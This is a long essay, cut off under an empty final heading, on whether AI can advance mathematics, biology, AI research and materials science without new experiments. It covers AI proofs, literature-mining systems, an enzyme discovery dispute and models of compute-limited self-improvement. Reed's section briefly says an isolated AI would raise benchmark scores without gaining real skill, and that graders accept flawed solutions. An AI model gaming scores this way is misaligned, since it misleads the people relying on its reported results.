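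On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. About 10,000 AI agents had worked together for 88 hours to construct a fluid flow that starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

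NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that outside mathematicians have compiled the Lean code and generally believe the proof. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it awards no prize until a solution has been in print for at least two years and won general acceptance. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

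The proof relied on an outside force, which the institute's rules allow, so it left open whether a fluid can blow up without one. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that a data file needed for a key step was still missing, so outsiders could not yet check the result in full.

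Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that day. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeros of a function, which determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. He worked with Claude on the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers. Additional checks were still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

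Certification tells mathematicians that a statement is true, but they also want to know why. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered parts of his own proof. Still, the many published theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis now have a firmer foundation, whether or not anyone can explain the proof. Understanding may also come later. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the code to 300,000 lines and that leading mathematicians are starting to understand the argument.

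### Experiments with numbers

Mathematicians have used computers to test the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. By 2021, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed this for trillions of zeros. Such a search resembles an experiment, because someone picks a case and runs the computation without knowing the result beforehand. A single zero off the line would refute the hypothesis, but finding trillions on it cannot prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros.

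Such evidence can mislead. A standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is slightly too high for every number anyone has tested. In 1914 the English mathematician J. E. Littlewood proved that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often. The first switch probably occurs near 10³¹⁶, far beyond the reach of any direct count, and no amount of testing could show that the switching never stops.

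Testing also helps mathematicians choose what to try to prove. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated an ideal, frictionless fluid in a cylinder, and its swirling seemed to grow without limit. A computer cannot follow a quantity to infinity, so the simulation was not a proof, but it gave mathematicians a specific case to try to prove. *Computer Proof 'Blows Up' Centuries-Old Fluid Equations* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) describes the 177-page computer-assisted proof that Hou and Jiajie Chen developed from it.

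These experiments differ from laboratory experiments because the axioms already determine the result. Like many experiments in AI research, they are limited by the speed of the computer rather than by physical processes such as cell division.

### What the theorem leaves open about water

The Navier–Stokes theorem has the form "if a fluid obeys these equations and somebody pushes it in this way, its speed grows without limit." Lean can verify the whole statement without evidence that a real fluid obeys the equations. Engineers believe water and air nearly always do, because they have compared the equations with measurements in pipes, rivers and wind tunnels.

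The equations would certainly stop describing real water in a blow-up, where the speed of the flow would grow without limit. They treat water as a continuous substance, although it consists of molecules, and the prize problem also assumes that water is incompressible. That assumption becomes poor as the flow approaches the speed of sound, about 1,500 metres per second in water.

So the theorem does lead to a conclusion about the world when combined with a physical fact. The equations predict that water would move infinitely fast under certain conditions, and real water never does, so the equations must be wrong under those conditions. Finding out what the water would do instead, or whether anyone could push it precisely enough to create those conditions, takes other physics and probably measurements. The practical consequences may be small. John D. Cook, a mathematical consultant, notes in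 *Navier-Stokes in the news* that engineers have solved the equations numerically for decades and that the prize concerns theoretical properties of little practical interest.

### Does mathematics refute the claim?

These proofs refute the claim that intelligence cannot expand knowledge without physical experiments. A theorem's conclusion is already contained in the axioms, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would gain no information from it. But anyone with a finite brain or computer can learn by working out what follows from known assumptions. Erdős, for example, had the axioms and still believed something false about sums of whole numbers.

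Another objection is that mathematics owes its questions to the physical world. The Week's *Proof* quotes a *Financial Times* editorial's claim that the subject has benefited from "a person moving through the material world". The Navier–Stokes equations did come from the study of real fluids, though Erdős's problem about sums owes much less to the physical world. The proof required no new experiment in either case.

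Kelly's argument still holds, but only for empirical knowledge, meaning knowledge of how the world happens to be. A biologist cannot deduce from a theorem which molecules an ageing cell contains. Yet even empirical knowledge can grow without a new experiment. Astronomers who calculate where Mars will be next year learn something about the world, because earlier observations support both the law of gravity and the planet's starting position. Reasoning can derive a lot from such premises, but it cannot supply them.

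Outside mathematics, the AI also lacks a reliable way to check its results. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that checking a candidate in mathematics takes negligible resources, while biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. An AI could propose ten thousand drugs as easily as ten thousand proofs, but a laboratory would have to test the drugs, and some that passed would still fail in patients.

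## Published papers: findings nobody had put together

Kelly's first premise was that even an AI that had read the whole scientific literature would lack the data it needed. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, thought the literature held more than its readers had noticed. Two groups of researchers may each publish half of an argument and never read each other's journals. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* illustrates his idea with a scientist trapped in the laboratory who has only papers to read but can still come up with new hypotheses.

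### Fish oil and cold fingers

Swanson's first example, from 1986, was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes clamp shut. Later researchers call his method the ABC model:

1. Choose a disease, C, and collect the bodily features, B, that papers associate with it. For Raynaud's these included thick blood, platelets that clump together easily and blood vessels that overreact.
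2. Search other papers for something, A, that changes those features. Papers on dietary fish oil reported that it made blood thinner, platelets less sticky and vessels less reactive.
3. Make sure that no paper already links A to C.
4. Read both sets of papers closely and work out whether A might treat C.

About 2,000 articles covered Raynaud's and 1,000 covered fish oil, which makes two million possible pairs. Swanson found the connection by luck and later turned it into a method.

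Swanson needed no new measurements to make his argument, but testing it meant giving patients fish oil. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College did so in a controlled trial with 32 people. In a letter to an information science journal, Swanson quoted their 1988 conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". In the full report, published in 1989, fish oil helped patients whose Raynaud's occurred by itself, but not those who had it as part of another disease. The trial was small, and no large one seems to have followed.

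Swanson next proposed, in 1988, that magnesium might prevent migraines, and he found eleven indirect connections between the two in published papers. Doctors could not predict from these connections whether magnesium would work. In 1996, one trial with 81 patients found that magnesium reduced the number of attacks, while another with 69 patients found no benefit.

### A bacterial puzzle for Google's Co-Scientist

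A language model can search for such connections in far more papers than Swanson could read. Google's Co-Scientist divides the work among several agents, which are copies of a model with different instructions. One agent proposes hypotheses, another reviews them against published observations, and a third ranks them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes how the system worked on a question from José Penadés's group at Imperial College London.

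cf-PICIs are pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a protein shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own shell but no tail. Penadés's group asked why the same cf-PICI nevertheless turns up in different bacterial species.

After about two days, the system's top hypothesis was that the shells can join up with the tails of many different phages, which lets them enter any bacteria those tails fit. The group had reached the same answer after years of laboratory work but had not yet published it, so the researchers could check the hypothesis against decisive experiments they had already done. Penadés told the BBC that the system's four other hypotheses also made sense, and that his group had begun working on one it had never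 considered.

However, a plausible hypothesis can still be wrong. The Co-Scientist paper also includes a hypothesis that cf-PICIs travel partly in vesicles, small bubbles that bacteria shed, and sometimes need no tail. The reviewing agent listed several observations in its favour. Vesicles play no part in the mechanism that the London group found, though that doesn't prove they never carry a cf-PICI. Both ideas fit the published observations, and it took laboratory results to favour one.

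The main objection to calling this a discovery is that Penadés's group had already published much of the answer. The title of its 2023 paper says that this family of DNA elements "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the system had received this paper in its background material. The paper lacked the idea that a shell could get its tail outside the cell. In 2023 the researchers still thought that cf-PICIs took tails only from phages infecting the same cell, which would make it hard for them to reach a new species.

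Penadés agreed that the pieces were already in print, though scattered, so the case closely resembles Swanson's fish oil work. *New Scientist* also suggested that the system may have got the answer because it missed the limitation that had held the humans back. If so, the oversight helped this time, but overlooking limitations will usually make a system's results worse.

The match is also only modest evidence of skill. If all five suggestions looked equally plausible, a random ranking would have had a one-in-five chance of putting the right one first. Getting the right answer onto the list at all was harder, but the 2023 paper had made that much easier.

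### Robin and a glaucoma drug

In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, introduced a system called Robin, which also analysed the results of the experiments it proposed. FutureHouse gave Robin tools for searching the literature and asked it to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

Robin suggested strengthening a layer of cells behind the retina that normally swallows debris from the light-sensing cells. It then listed existing drugs that might do this, and people tested a first batch on cultured cells. One of the drugs that worked blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. After analysing the data, Robin proposed more drugs, including another ROCK blocker called ripasudil, which worked even better. It also proposed measuring gene activity in treated cells. The measurements showed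 increased activity in ABCA1, the gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells.

The candidates came from the literature, and tests in cell cultures showed which of them worked. Choosing an existing drug also saves some later testing, because doctors in Japan have prescribed ripasudil eye drops for glaucoma since 2014 and know a good deal about their side effects.

FutureHouse said that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. Even if that is true, the novelty is fairly narrow, because eye researchers already knew ROCK blockers well, and Souska Zandi and colleagues had connected ROCK with macular degeneration in 2015. A more serious limitation is that FutureHouse showed an effect only on cells in a dish. Only a trial with patients can show whether getting cells to swallow more debris saves anyone's sight.

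### Repeats in the DNA of a virus

Besides papers, biologists publish the DNA sequences they read. The databases of these sequences double in size every four years, according to *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. Biologists search them with programs that look for features specified in advance, so the programs miss unusual features that nobody thought to specify. A human expert might notice such features but can look at only a tiny part of the data.

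Yoon and his colleagues work at Anthropic, which announced their result in September 2026. They gave a team of AI agents a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins and asked them to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

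One report began with an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme gene in a phage. The agent noted a repeating pattern visible "by eye", counted the repeats and searched the literature for anything similar. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, a row of repeats stores the guides that direct an enzyme to its target. The Anthropic team proposed that the enzyme, a neighbouring gene and the repeats form a single system, which the team called ART.

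If the repeats have a function, the phage should copy them into RNA. The scientists could test this without a new experiment, because other researchers had already infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria with such a phage and published their RNA measurements. Constantin reports that RNA from the repeats made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A phage would be unlikely to make so much RNA from useless DNA. Anthropic also found in its own laboratory tests that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs.

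Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs or what it does for the phage, and these questions are harder to answer from existing data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that ART might be a new way to edit genes, though Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* notes that he called the finding preliminary. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, agreed that the finding was interesting but said the results do not demonstrate gene editing. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* also quotes Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, who said that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

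### Who found it first

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports the group had been sharing its research with Claude.

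Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022. He says his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found on its own. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

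Mestre told reporters that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, made a similar point, noting that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that had already described such an enzyme in one giant phage and the stretch of DNA beside it. The newer claim is that this stretch contains repeats and belongs to a larger family of systems.

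The dispute matters more for who deserves the credit than for whether the discovery needed new experiments. If Mestre is right, his group recognised the system largely by analysing existing data, and if Anthropic is also right, two groups did so independently. It is still uncertain how much time the AI saved. Comparing 21.5 hours with four years would be misleading if the agents had help from people who knew what to look for, or if Mestre's group spent part of those years learning things about the enzymes that the agents never tried to find out.

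### Errors and gaps in the record

Recombining papers produces a huge number of hypotheses. If every medical topic has published links to 200 others, following two links from a disease leads to as many as 40,000 candidates, and laboratories already have more untested ideas than they can handle. The value of a system like Co-Scientist therefore depends on how often its top candidates turn out to be right. As in mathematics, we can't estimate that rate from a few celebrated successes. Zitnik acknowledges that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but says the evidence for a full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

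Another problem is that some published findings are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible links, of which 100 are real. Their tests detect 80 of the real links and give false positives for 45 (5 percent) of the other 900. If journals publish only positive results, readers see 125 links, of which 64 percent are real. An ABC argument needs two real links, and the chance that both are real is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41 percent.

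Several separate connections help. Swanson had three between fish oil and Raynaud's, and with these numbers the chance that at least one would hold is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 79 percent.

But this assumes that the three are independent, and they might all depend on the same few patients or the same faulty method. Even if every link is real, fish oil may thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood may accompany Raynaud's without causing it.

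In 2021 Timothy Errington and colleagues reported on their attempt to repeat 193 experiments from prominent cancer papers. None of the papers gave enough detail to repeat its experiments without asking the original authors. The team managed to repeat 50 experiments, and the effects were typically 85 percent smaller than the published ones. An AI that takes such papers at face value will build on effects that are exaggerated or absent. A more critical reader would trust the papers less, but still could not recover details of the procedure that nobody wrote down.

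In the example above, 875 of the 1,000 tests found nothing. If those results stay unpublished, an AI may also keep proposing links that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned.

Erick Turner and colleagues measured such a gap in 2008, using 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a form that suggested success. Someone who read every published trial would have thought that 94 percent of them had worked, while the agency judged 51 percent of all 74 positive.

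Turner's group found this without running any new trials, because the results were already in the agency's files. A very clever reader of the journals might have suspected the problem, since trials of that size should fail more than 6 percent of the time even when a drug works, but would have needed access to the files to learn which trials had failed.

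## AI research: experiments that run on computers

An AI that doubts the result of a computer experiment can often run it again, but it can't repeat an antidepressant trial on a computer. The CORE-Bench test measures whether an AI model, given the code and data behind a published paper, can rerun the work and reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

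Training a neural network is an experiment too. Researchers change the data, the network's design or the training procedure, then measure how well the trained network performs. The network in the computer is the thing under study, not a simulation of it. The program and its data determine the outcome, apart from some randomness, but nobody knows a quicker way to learn the outcome than to run the program. An AI that could only use computers could still invent a training method, test it and improve it, which it could not do with a drug or an alloy.

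Kelly's point that experiments go at the pace of their subject therefore applies less here. More chips make a training run faster or let more runs happen in parallel, so the limit is mostly the supply of computing power. AI companies seem to use most of theirs for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development computing for final training runs and the other 90 percent for experiments.

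### Small runs in place of large ones

Researchers rarely test an idea at full size, because a single run would cost too much. They try it on small models and extrapolate. A language model's loss is a number that measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls in a fairly regular way as the computing used in training grows. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, and a common form is

loss = floor + *a* / *C*ᵇ,

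where *C* is the amount of computing, the floor is a level that no amount of computing can beat, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the small runs.

Suppose a team has to choose between two training methods for a run of 100,000 units of computing. It tries both at 1, 10 and 100 units, which costs 222 units in total instead of 200,000. These are made-up values for how far the loss stays above the floor:

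| Units of computing | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.738 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| 100,000 (extrapolated) | 0.328 | 0.334 |

The new method wins every small test, but its lead shrinks from 10 percent to about 8 and then 5. The fitted curves cross at about 18,500 units, so the old method is the better choice for the large run. A team that had tested only at 1 unit would have chosen wrongly. Even with three sizes, a small chance variation could reverse the choice. If the new method's last small run came out at 0.595 instead of 0.605, its extrapolated value would drop to about 0.32 and it would seem to win. The real curve may also bend beyond the largest test.

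Anthropic ran into the problem of scale in April 2026, when it had a team of AI agents study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But Anthropic reported that the result did not carry over cleanly to models as large as the ones it deploys.

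Small tests can also make a good idea look useless. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models, but 2.5 a year in the largest. If so, anyone who ran only small models would miss much of the benefit. In an extreme version of this idea, better algorithms do nothing until someone buys enough computing power to use them, so an AI that improved itself on a fixed set of chips would soon stop improving.

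Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation. Computing power has grown so fast that researchers had little reason to look for methods other than those that work well at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, people or AI systems might find methods that make better use of small runs.

### Can thinking replace computing?

A cleverer researcher might get by with fewer experiments by designing them better or discarding bad ideas beforehand. Economists describe how far one input can stand in for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will use about σ percent more computing per researcher:

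σ = (percentage change in *K*/*L*) / (percentage change in *w*/*r*),

where *K* is research computing, *L* is labour, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of computing. The usual formula for the research effort *F* that the two produce together is

*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where γ sets the relative weight of computing.

If AI greatly increases the supply of research labour, the effect on research effort depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With equal weights and computing fixed at 1, raising labour from 1 to 100 increases research effort about thirtyfold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, the same increase does not quite double research effort, and even infinite labour would only double it.

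In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that thinking can replace computing rather well.

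However, the leading models also grew, and researchers can learn little about a 2024 model from an experiment that was large in 2016. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. The cost of each one rose faster than wages, and σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

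If σ is above 1, AI systems that do research could plausibly set off runaway progress in software without any new chips. If σ is below 1, runaway progress would require each improvement to help produce further improvements so strongly that even a fixed number of human researchers would set it off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu's data are not enough to show which of the two estimates is right. They have 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. They assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs that year, though the two sources probably define research and training differently. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates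 if the true ratio was constant. If it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The first estimate also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the line.

The second version multiplies the number of experiments by a factor *x* for extrapolation. If researchers can predict accurately from runs a thousandth of full size, *x* is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu treat *x* as fixed, but an AI that could extrapolate from runs a tenth as large would get ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips. The crossing curves show why there may be a limit to how much can be learned about a large run from a small one.

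Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on σ inconclusive. They suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the computing bottleneck out of its model and addresses only when AI labour can replace human labour.

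### How strong the feedback loop is

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make AI progress speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or computing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

1. The first is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
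2. The second is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
3. The third is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. They put it at 6.5.

The second number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point must make research at least about 15 percent more productive.

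To see whether it does, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Early studies had found no clear benefit from AI for programmers, but in March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09, or 9 percent per point. The product is then about 0.6, so each round of the loop produces a smaller gain than the one before. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

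The fourfold figure is self-reported, and both Anthropic and Cunningham's group think it is too high. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The calculation also leaves out the money that better models earn, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger, and their margin of error is so wide that a few more months of data could change that conclusion.

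They also cite contrary evidence from a test by the research organisation METR, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Returns to paying people levelled off much later, and each 1 percent gain in speed from human work cost about $2,500. The agents' results came from a single run.

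### What AI researchers can and cannot yet do

Anthropic gives every new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

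These figures are the company's own, and they come from an unusually convenient kind of experiment. Timing the code and checking its correctness quickly shows whether each attempt succeeded, much as a proof checker does in mathematics. A 52-fold speedup here doesn't make research as a whole 52 times faster, because much of it involves no such code and some code has little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

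Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 to the researchers' choices 51 percent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. This suggests that the models are improving, but it doesn't show that they have better judgment than the researchers, because the sample included only moments when the researchers had just made a mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its newer model Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff and had not crossed the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

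*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study by an outside group, tested an AI agent on research that has no automatic score. The group used the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about how to detect that the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, the agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

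The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their first ideas resembled those the human authors had started with, but they gave up the ambitious ones after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and spent most of the remaining days writing a paper to argue that what it was looking for did not exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

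Neither agent used all its computing, and both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. So these projects were limited by poor judgment about which experiments to run and which failures were meaningful, and more chips would not have fixed that. In a repeat of the second project, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent all the money in just over two days but ended with many of the same faults.

Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company limits the model's help with frontier AI research.

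It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. Anthropic argues that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. It says Claude does this work well. Anthropic may be right, but it adds that progress then depends largely on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly, so less reliance on good judgment would mean more reliance on computing power.

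### Practice outside the data centre

Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even if the loop becomes self-sustaining and AI systems in a data centre quickly become superhuman at AI research, they would not become good at most other things. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An isolated AI would keep raising its scores on tests of, say, running a company, without getting better at running one.

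Reed thinks AI systems become good at what they can practise. They learned to program well because the internet is full of programs, and a program is the finished work. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. He compares this to training the chess program AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says learning more from each example would not help if there are no relevant examples.

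He also doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap. The AI would have to judge its own success at tasks it does not yet understand, and even in programming, automatic graders accept many solutions that the people running a project would reject. Some of the missing information also doesn't exist yet. For instance, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it to them. Companies would therefore have to put their systems to work in the economy and learn from the results.

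Reed's argument is close to Kelly's, with markets in place of cells. He admits that parts of it are a guess. His claim that the data do not exist is too strong when applied to science, since existing measurements helped support the finding of repeating phage DNA by Anthropic's agents. He is more convincing about tasks whose success depends on what particular people want.

The best reply is that an AI could be deployed without these skills if it had learned how to acquire them quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a way of learning from very few examples that still works during use. Reed doubts that anyone could recognise a good learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. But researchers could test each method on thousands of existing tasks that are new to the system, such as games, obscure programming languages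 and old scientific data. A system that learned those quickly would probably learn other things quickly too, although nobody can be sure that this would include negotiating a contract.

Even then, the system would have to collect its experience in the world, so the reply bears only on how much experience it would need. How long it takes to collect that experience would depend on the task. A designer of small drones can crash several prototypes in a day and learn something from each, whereas someone testing a treatment for Alzheimer's disease may wait years for the first result.

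## Materials: known laws that are too costly to compute

An AI that studies crystals can only run a model of them on its chips, whereas one that studies neural networks can run the networks themselves. In principle, the model of a crystal could be excellent. Physicists have had the Schrödinger equation, which governs the electrons in ordinary matter, since 1926. It needs corrections for heavy elements, but nobody expects it to fail inside a battery or a solar cell. Chemists still make materials and measure them, largely because solving the equation exactly takes far too much computing.

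titotal built an argument about superintelligence on this in another essay from 2023. An AI with internet access can look up every law of physics that matters in daily life, he wrote, but it still has to work out what those laws imply, and its computing time is limited. His example comes from his own field.

### The price of an exact answer

In many solids, there is a range of energies that no electron can have. The width of this range is the band gap, which determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. Silicon has a band gap of about 1.1 electronvolts (eV), and diamond about 5.5 eV. titotal asks how long it would take to compute the band gap of any new crystal to within 1 percent.

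An exact answer requires the wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. If a program divides space into *K* points along each of its three dimensions, one electron can be in *K*³ places, and the number of arrangements of *N* electrons is

(*K*³)^*N* = *K*^(3*N*).

The repeating unit of table salt, one sodium and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. With only 10 points per dimension, the program would have to store 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Because electrons are interchangeable, the program could store each distinct arrangement just once, but that would still leave about 10⁵⁴ numbers.

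Physicists therefore solve easier equations. The most popular method, density functional theory (DFT), works with the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. DFT would be exact if physicists had the right formula for one of its terms, which covers the subtler ways electrons affect each other, but they have to approximate it. The simplest approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas.

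The GW method usually starts from a DFT result and corrects the energy of each electron:

corrected energy = DFT energy + (GW value of the approximated term − DFT value of that term).

The GW method is named after the two quantities it multiplies. G describes how an electron travels through the material, and W is the repulsion between two electrons after other electrons have shifted and weakened it.

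The cost of LDA typically grows as *N*³ and that of GW as *N*⁴, so doubling the number of electrons makes LDA take 8 times as long and GW 16 times. titotal imagined a computer with 128 processor cores that needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

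LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two, and even the slower method, GW, misses titotal's target of 1 percent. He reports that a quick version of GW can still be off by 20 percent or more, and that a fuller version is off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 11 percent for zinc oxide and 8 percent for diamond. He took these errors from a 2006 graph in *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory*, by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev. He concluded that current techniques cannot guarantee an error within 1 percent, however long the computation runs.

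### Why 19,000 years became 16 hours

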